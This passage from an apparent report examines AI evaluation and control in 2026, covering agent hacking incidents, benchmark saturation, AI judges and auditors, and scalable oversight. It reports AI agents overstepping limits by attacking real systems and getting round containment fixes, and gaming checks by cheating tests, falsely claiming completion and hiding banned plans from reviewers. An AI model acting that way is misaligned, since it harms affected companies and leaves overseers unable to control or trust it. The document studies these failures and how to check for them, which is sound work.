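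Some of the repairs would make tests only slightly less realistic. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking, but a monitor that stops the run when the agent leaves its assignment would not. OpenAI now uses AI monitors to read its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. It estimates that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Carlucci and colleagues doubted that such a notification delay was short enough, but it probably would have been in this case. The agents took most of 13 hours to go from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of them, though a faster attack would leave staff less time to respond.

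Restricting internet access has a bigger drawback, because tests can then miss abilities and tendencies that appear only online. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is building controls that would let agents reach some sites but not others. It is also adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

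### Containment errors or a lack of control?

These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering mistakes, in which someone left a connection open, set an impossible task or forgot to tell the agent what was off limits. In July Anthropic called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents use, the tendency to attack systems outside the task fell more than 100-fold.

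The other reading is that developers did not control the systems they were measuring. Containment errors explain how agents reached real targets, but not why some kept attacking after recognising that the targets were real. At AISI, no barrier failed, yet some agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. OpenAI repaired its containment, but its agents got around the repair in about two days. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot".

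Hugging Face went to the police before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by Out-Law, that the incident was a publicity stunt.

Knowing where the behaviour came from can help separate the two readings. If a faulty test caused it, it should disappear when the test is sound, whereas the model will carry it into other settings if training taught it. OpenAI's review of its training records favours the second explanation. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the experimental model.

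Evidence from outsiders is more limited. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. All three questions were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation.

Repeating the tests with solvable tasks and clear limits would also help. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction is evidence of this kind and supports the first reading, but the result is preliminary and comes from the company itself. Even if the full reduction carried over, seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have joined, and a single agent can post a way out for the others to use.

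None of the three organisations lost control in the narrow sense, because they all stopped their agents and recovered with bearable harm. But the working definition of human control includes stopping a system in time, and by that definition OpenAI did not have control of its agents between 8 and 20 July. The engineering explanation fits Anthropic's open connection best, but it fits OpenAI's case poorly because staff had seen the behaviour, fixed what they thought was wrong and restarted the test.

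In its later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution, to test whether a model will break the rules when it cannot otherwise succeed. Good behaviour on this task will be reassuring only if the model doesn't recognise it, and Anthropic's public description of the task may end up in future models' training data.

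## Is evaluation keeping pace with capability?

Anthropic's misconfigured hacking task may stop being useful if future models learn about it in training. More often, a test stops being useful because models become good enough to pass it. To keep pace with developers, evaluators need tasks hard enough that each new model fails some of them, enough time to test the model before its release, and enough money and qualified people to do the work. In 2026, important tests in mathematics, hacking and software engineering became too easy for models, and many outside evaluators were short of time, money and staff.

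### How fast models saturate hard tests

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or show the limits of their ability. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, became saturated in about 14 months. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in many FrontierMath problems and cut the tier to 43 problems.

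An AI model achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, about six months after its release. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In the foundation's September tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is better for comparing models because they all use the same software. But an upper bound on Astra's ability would have to come from the higher score, which is too close to 100% to provide one.

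Hacking tests have become obsolete even faster. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his company's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to The Next Web's *AI’s hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026). His firm uses AI to attack its clients' systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress how good such agents are. But Stanford's 2026 AI Index also found that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

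Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. The models may then be weaker than they look, but evaluators still can't use the test to establish an upper limit on what they can do.

In January 2025, Karnofsky wrote in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that it already appeared difficult to create a durable benchmark. He doubted that this was just an artefact of measurement, because practical uses of AI were also growing quickly. He warned governments that a risk may already be too high if they wait until it is well understood.

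### METR's task suite

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but METR can measure it only with the tasks it has. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, then fits a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If a model solves nearly every task, METR has too few failures to locate its time horizon, which could be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them.

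In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This made its estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in February METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), which put the upper end at 5.5 times the central estimate.

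Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also became more sensitive to METR's choices of method. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, and the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In June it couldn't produce a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often.

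METR released a new version of its time-horizon evaluation on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new version includes tasks far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which repeats a report in The Information, GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

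The update shows that evaluators can catch up with models, at least on tasks that a program can check. Models can still do poorly on tasks that depend on judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they did worse than people. But METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

### Ruling out danger without a failed test

Saturation matters for control because developers have often justified releasing a model by showing that it failed tests of dangerous abilities. If a model fails every hard hacking task, and the testers elicited its full ability, its developer can argue that it couldn't carry out a serious attack. Once the model passes, it may still be harmless in practice, but the developer has to rule out the danger by judgement instead.

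Anthropic had used tests to rule out dangerous AI research abilities in earlier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests. The company therefore asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher there, and they said it couldn't. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, which also drew on a survey of how staff used the model, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

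In May, METR reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. A larger survey would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't help if the researchers all misjudged the model in the same way.

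METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but by then it had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but some of that evidence became available only after the release, too late to inform Anthropic's decision.

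METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's capability threshold for this is met when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point and invited METR to investigate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

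The investigators' plausible estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Even with unusual access to internal data, the investigators could not establish whether the pace had at least doubled. Outsiders have less evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important parts to protect its research from competitors.

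### What two more years of doubling would require

METR's November suite can measure longer time horizons, but continued growth would soon exceed its range. Suppose a suite's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, just matching the best model's time horizon, and that horizon doubles every four months. After two years, or six doublings, the longest tasks would have to take 16 × 2⁶ = 1,024 hours each, or about 26 working weeks, to match it.

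Evaluators also need human baselines, records of how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. The table shows the cost of paying two people to complete each of 50 new tasks at each length, excluding the cost of building the tasks. It uses $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in another study, as reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

| Months from the start | Length of each task | Working weeks per task | Total hours of human work | Cost of human baselines |
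|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 0.4 | 1,600 | $240,000 |
| 8 | 64 hours | 1.6 | 6,400 | $960,000 |
| 16 | 256 hours | 6.4 | 25,600 | $3.8 million |
| 24 | 1,024 hours | 25.6 | 102,400 | $15.4 million |

The last row represents about 50 years of full-time work. The real cost would be higher, because METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only but would have to pay for the failed ones too. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post written before METR published its Mythos result, called for tasks lasting from 16 hours to 5 days and asked why METR had added so few. The expense of human baselines is probably part of the reason.

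A large AI company or a government could afford $15 million, but time is the harder problem. While one person spends 26 weeks on a task, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8, so evaluators would have to start timing people long before any model could do the task. They can't divide the task among many people to save time, because METR wants each task to be a single piece of work that is hard to split up.

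Evaluators can avoid the delay of timing people on long tasks by estimating how long the tasks would take. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. But if METR estimates 500 hours for a task that would take a person 250, it will overstate the ability of any model that completes the task.

The result also depends heavily on how fast the horizon grows. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the tasks must reach about 1,600 hours in two years. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, they need to reach only about 170 hours, or just over four working weeks.

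It is also uncertain whether multiplying task length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with task length, but the suite contained very few tasks longer than 16 hours, so it provides little evidence about whether progress from 16 hours to 1,024 would be faster or slower than in the past.

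### Time, money and people

Even with suitable tasks, evaluators need time to run them. METR usually gives a model six attempts at each task. The resulting thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. By August 2026, METR had still not published time horizons for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

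Some outside testers told Axios in July that they were getting days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, blames this on the arrangement being voluntary, because testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

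If AI speeds up AI research, each round of development could leave even less time to check a new model before it starts helping to build the next one, as Rodriguez points out. Developers could test for longer before they use a model internally, but they would give up some of the speed.

Harder tests can be expensive even without human baselines. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which seems reckless given what OpenAI's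 agents did to Hugging Face.

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person nonprofit that relies mainly on philanthropy and receives free computing credits from the major AI companies. In its *Progress Report* in late 2025, METR said each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

The companies it evaluates spend far more. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, one person would use $5 million worth in about seven months. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but outside evaluators may not.

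Companies are also hiring for safety. The working weeks that OpenAI documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access similar to its employees'. These changes will help, but the six are a fifth of METR's 30 staff and would be working at just one company.

METR found in early 2026 that uplift studies, the main alternative to benchmarks, had also become harder to run. People may be unwilling to join the comparison group, which has to work without AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

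### New abilities and old tests

An evaluator with enough hard tasks, time, money and staff could still test for the wrong thing. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

Evaluations can overstate capability as well as understate it. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. When METR judged AI agents' work as a whole instead of scoring it by program, their performance dropped substantially. Their scores on the original tasks would therefore make them look more useful at work than they are.

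A test can also understate the danger. The researcher Lun Wang argues that tests built for old abilities miss new kinds of ability. If a model gets better at a known skill, evaluators can write harder tasks, although they may have trouble paying for them. Those tasks may not reveal a different kind of skill. Evaluators could not have learned from an agent's ExploitGym score, for example, that hundreds of agents could share discoveries through a package store and attack another company together.

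Evaluators can find surprising behaviour by reading records of what models did, so Wang's argument doesn't mean they will always miss a new ability. OpenAI staff noticed agents using the package store before the Hugging Face attack, although they didn't realise this was important. But evaluators who rely on such records learn about an ability only after a model has used it.

### Ways to catch up

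Evaluators are building harder cyber tests. In late June 2026 the testing company Irregular launched a benchmark of realistic attacks, such as breaking into a restricted network, and Wiz and Vals AI are building rival benchmarks. Anthropic has also said it will work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a shared way to score both whether a jailbreak works and how much damage it could do (The Next Web). These tests should restore some of the lost information, but evaluators will have to keep replacing them if models improve at the current rate.

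Open-ended measures might last longer because they have no pass mark. One example is METR's "expenditure horizon", the spending level below which an AI agent can make an improvement for less money than a person, and above which the person is cheaper. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, The Decoder reports.

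A better model could raise that figure without reaching a maximum score, at least while the training program can still be made faster. But the estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, because it came from interviews with two contributors and a calculation by an AI model. The contest also measures only one kind of research, so a safety team would need similar contests for other dangerous abilities.

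Companies can also measure how often AI agents succeed at their employees' real work, which gets harder as their projects do. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success on research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Real tasks aren't artificially tidy like those in a benchmark. However, people change which tasks they give an agent as they learn what it can do, so part of the rise could come from choosing tasks better. Outsiders also have to trust the company's records.

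Another approach is to combine many tests into one index. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model from the overall pattern of scores. When models score near the maximum on an old test, Epoch can add a harder one and place it on the same scale using models that have taken both. The index is good for tracking general progress but less useful for deciding whether a particular model can help make a weapon, because a model with an average overall score may still be exceptionally good at chemistry.

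Some evidence suggests that evaluators have more time than benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with company data on real research tasks. The task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was only around nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also found that this length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

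This is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run a whole research programme unaided. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can usually tell whether it has broken in, and a success rate far below 80% may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Developers could also choose to slow down. In the earlier example, if the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, the tasks would need to reach only 128 hours after two years, and the human baselines would cost about $1.9 million instead of $15.4 million. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, Dario Amodei published a second essay on pacing AI in late 2026 that set out what legislation should include.

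Companies would need a common measure of how fast they are moving to slow down by an agreed amount. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Like an expenditure horizon, perplexity has no pass mark, and calculating it takes little compute. But later training can make a model much better at hacking or research without lowering its perplexity, so a company could meet a limit on perplexity while its models' dangerous abilities kept growing quickly.

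## Can AI systems be trusted to evaluate AI systems?

Outside evaluators are short of time, money and staff, and AI models are cheap. Developers and testers therefore use models to score other models' answers, search those models for hidden faults and look for ways to fix the faults.

People can judge open-ended answers well, but they are slow and expensive, and often disagree with one another. A simple program is fast but can do little more than compare an answer with a stored one. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, describes AI judges as an attempt to get flexible judgement without the cost of human labelling.

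### AI judges and automated auditors

An evaluator gives an AI judge an answer and some context, such as the question and a scoring guide, and the judge returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, describes judges that compare two answers and judges that score a single answer. Comparisons pick up small differences, but comparing every pair of 100 models takes 4,950 comparisons. Single scores require fewer judgements, but they may shift if the evaluator changes the judge. Newer judges are agents that can investigate before they decide, for example by running code instead of only reading it. Developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect the next model's behaviour.

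An automated auditor questions a model at length to find out what is wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works by planting the faults themselves. They trained each copy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained it not to admit it. With two methods for each step, they produced 56 models. Their auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An AI judge counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

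The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best extra tool. That tool used another model to write many varied fragments of text, which the tested model then continued outside the usual chat format.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the tougher training against confessing. Some tools produced useful evidence on their own but didn't help the auditor, because the auditor underused them or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess.

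All 56 models had a hidden fault, so these figures give the auditor's detection rate but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model. A stronger auditor would probably find more. But an auditor that misses four in ten planted faults, even with ten guesses, can't support a claim that a model has none.

### Automated safety researchers

Anthropic has also used AI to look for ways to fix alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks.

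Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark secret from them.

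For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, proposed methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Luck also inflated the agents' result, since it was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

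Companies may want a current model to align a stronger successor, and a further experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than the model it was training. An AI auditor, Petri, ran the audit, and Sonnet 5 had been choosing data to raise that same score, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems that Petri misses.

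Monitoring after the runs found that agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and in others it had tried to hide from the reviewer that a plan was banned. None of these methods was among those the researchers reported. But the agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Opus 4.8, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model recognised in copies of itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

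### The regress of checkers

A tool that checks an AI system must itself be checked. If people check it with another AI tool, they need a reason to trust that tool too. To end the regress, they need a check that they can verify themselves or already have good reason to trust.

Evaluators sometimes test AI judges mostly against labels from another model rather than from humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested AI judges on 54 examples of code. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure whether one model agrees with another.

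Anthropic had a more serious case of this in early 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 confirms that staff used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. A misaligned model could have used that work to hide its own faults. Anthropic concluded that the risk was not significant with Opus 4.6, because it considered its usual training unlikely to produce dangerous goals and had found no evidence of any. But it warned that teams may come to accept code changes they don't fully understand, and said it was developing mitigations.

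The lack of evidence is a partly circular reason, since some of the tests ran on software that the model had helped to repair. Outside tests that used other software don't have that flaw, and neither does Anthropic's confidence in its training methods. So the conclusion is plausible, but the in-house results support it less than they appear to. Mowshowitz reports that the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed using the model to repair test software among his top concerns about the release, along with how much of the evaluation Claude models had carried out.

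The regress could also run from one generation of models to the next. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a plan in which people first confirm that one AI agent is trustworthy. That agent helps produce the evidence that its successor is safe, and so on for each new model, with people doing less of the work each time. The researchers argue that this could end in catastrophe even if the agents never try to sabotage the work. An honest mistake in one assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned model, which would then help assess the next one.

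### Shared errors

Adding a second checker, like repeating an alignment test, helps only as far as the two miss different faults. Suppose each checker misses a share m of all faults, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two AI checkers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. If they share all their blind spots, they miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing. Running more copies of one model is cheap, but they will all miss the faults that model can't recognise.

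*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they match on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, which gives a similarity of 0.5. The paper's measure extends this calculation to account for whether the models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

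In a study that compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own may therefore get a less independent evaluation than it expects.

AI judges can also favor models that resemble them. When nine models judged the answers of 39 others to hard exam questions, every judge tended to give higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

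These models are now old, and multiple-choice mistakes may not predict which acts of deception a judge would miss. Bowkis and colleagues still expect shared errors to affect automated safety research, because the AI systems doing the research may share weights, training data and methods. If a hundred experiments rely on the same wrong assumption, anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

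### How much human labelling can a judge save?

A judge that is usually right can still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and scores other models by how often they agree with it. Model A gets those 80 right plus 5 more, so its true score is 85. Model B gets the same 80 right plus 15 more, so its true score is 95. But A shares 15 of the judge's 20 wrong answers, so the judge scores it 95, while B shares only 5 and scores 85.

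Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a reversal happens on yes-or-no questions whenever the tested models correctly answer every question that the judge answers correctly. They also show that when we know only that a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time, we can rely on its ranking of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. The best models usually differ by a few points.

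Evaluators can correct the judge's bias if people also label some of the answers. The number of human labels the judge saves depends on the correlation, again written ρ, between its verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited verdicts from the judge, the best correction makes each human label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 human labels then still needs at least 500. In their experiments, savings of more than half were rare and appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

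The limit is particularly strict for safety tests because most replies are safe. If a model behaves safely 99% of the time, a judge must classify more than 99% of its replies correctly before it can cut the labelling needed by more than half. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected judge improves most on human labels alone when the rate being measured is close to 50%.

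### Debate and oversight by weaker systems

Once a new model is more capable than any model people trust, they have to oversee it with something weaker. In an encouraging early result, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

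In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the odds of successful oversight change as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer rated D points below its opponent in a game wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), so one that is 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, allowing for intermediate overseers.

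| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Each debater is meant to point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed. More capable judges generally did better in the study, though they had hardly any advantage on one of the four question sets. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judges.

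Even debate succeeds only about half the time, which is far from enough for a dangerous system. The experiment also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. A debater might also support a false claim with an argument so long and tangled that nobody can find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on the conditions under which debate remains reliable despite such arguments.

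Developers could also build a chain in which each model supervises one only slightly stronger. Whether this helps depends on the task. Suppose skill at the task rises in step with general ability, and an overseer has even odds of success against a model of equal ability. An overseer 400 Elo points below the model it supervises then succeeds 9% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps with 200-point gaps, each of which succeeds 24% of the time. Both steps have to succeed, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time.

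If the task itself gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, one step succeeds 76% of the time and two steps together succeed 83% of the time. Adding more steps eventually lowers the success rate, which is 80% with four. A chain of overseers therefore needs tasks on which detecting a fault is much easier than hiding one.

### When checking is easier than producing

Many tasks are easier to check than to do, which is the best answer to the regress. It takes some work to find two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. If checking is that easy, people can use a simple tool they understand to check the work of a system they don't understand.

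Machine-checked mathematical proofs are the clearest case in which people can verify an AI's work without relying on another AI. A model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from fixed logical rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether the author is a student or a deceptive superhuman AI. Experts can inspect the kernel, and others can write their own version to compare results. People also have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant, since a valid proof of the wrong theorem is useless. A proof in ordinary prose gives much less assurance, and Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that models write convincing but false ones.

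The automated researchers at Anthropic had a weaker version of this advantage, because benchmarks could score each method within hours. Much of safety research can't be scored that way. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Checking whether a program runs is a crisp task, while judging whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe to deploy is a fuzzy one. They argue that human judgement on the fuzzy task is systematically flawed, so an AI that learns from it will learn the flaws too.

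Training can make the remaining errors harder to find. If developers reward AI for research that reviewers approve of, training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

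Many current errors are easier to catch. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A person can often expose this by rerunning the code, but people can't rerun a year of research to check its judgement about how a future model will behave.

Human researchers make mistakes too, and most sciences eventually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. But a company that wrongly judges a powerful model to be safe may discover the error only by deploying it.

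Slow feedback is a problem even when a failure is measurable. An agent that needs 30 minutes to test an idea can test 48 a day on one machine. If the failure appears only after five days of work, the same machine can test only 73 ideas a year. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because its results take longer to come back.

### Keeping people in charge

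People can check a random sample of a judge's verdicts themselves. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) recommends using such a sample to estimate how often the judge catches real faults and how often it raises false alarms, then allowing for both. Suppose the judge catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If it flags 3% of a new model's replies, the true share of bad replies, r, satisfies

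0.03 = 0.80r + 0.02(1 − r)

which gives about 1.3%. The answer is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, however. After checking 1,000 good replies, people would know only that this rate was between roughly 1% and 3%, so r could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%. Spot checks therefore have to be large when misbehaviour is rare, and they only work if the people doing them can still recognise a bad reply without help.

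Another safeguard is to use an older model as the judge, because people have had longer to learn its faults. According to a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to grade some of Mythos Preview's work and to review transcripts. But an older judge will usually be weaker, and one from the same company may share the new model's blind spots.

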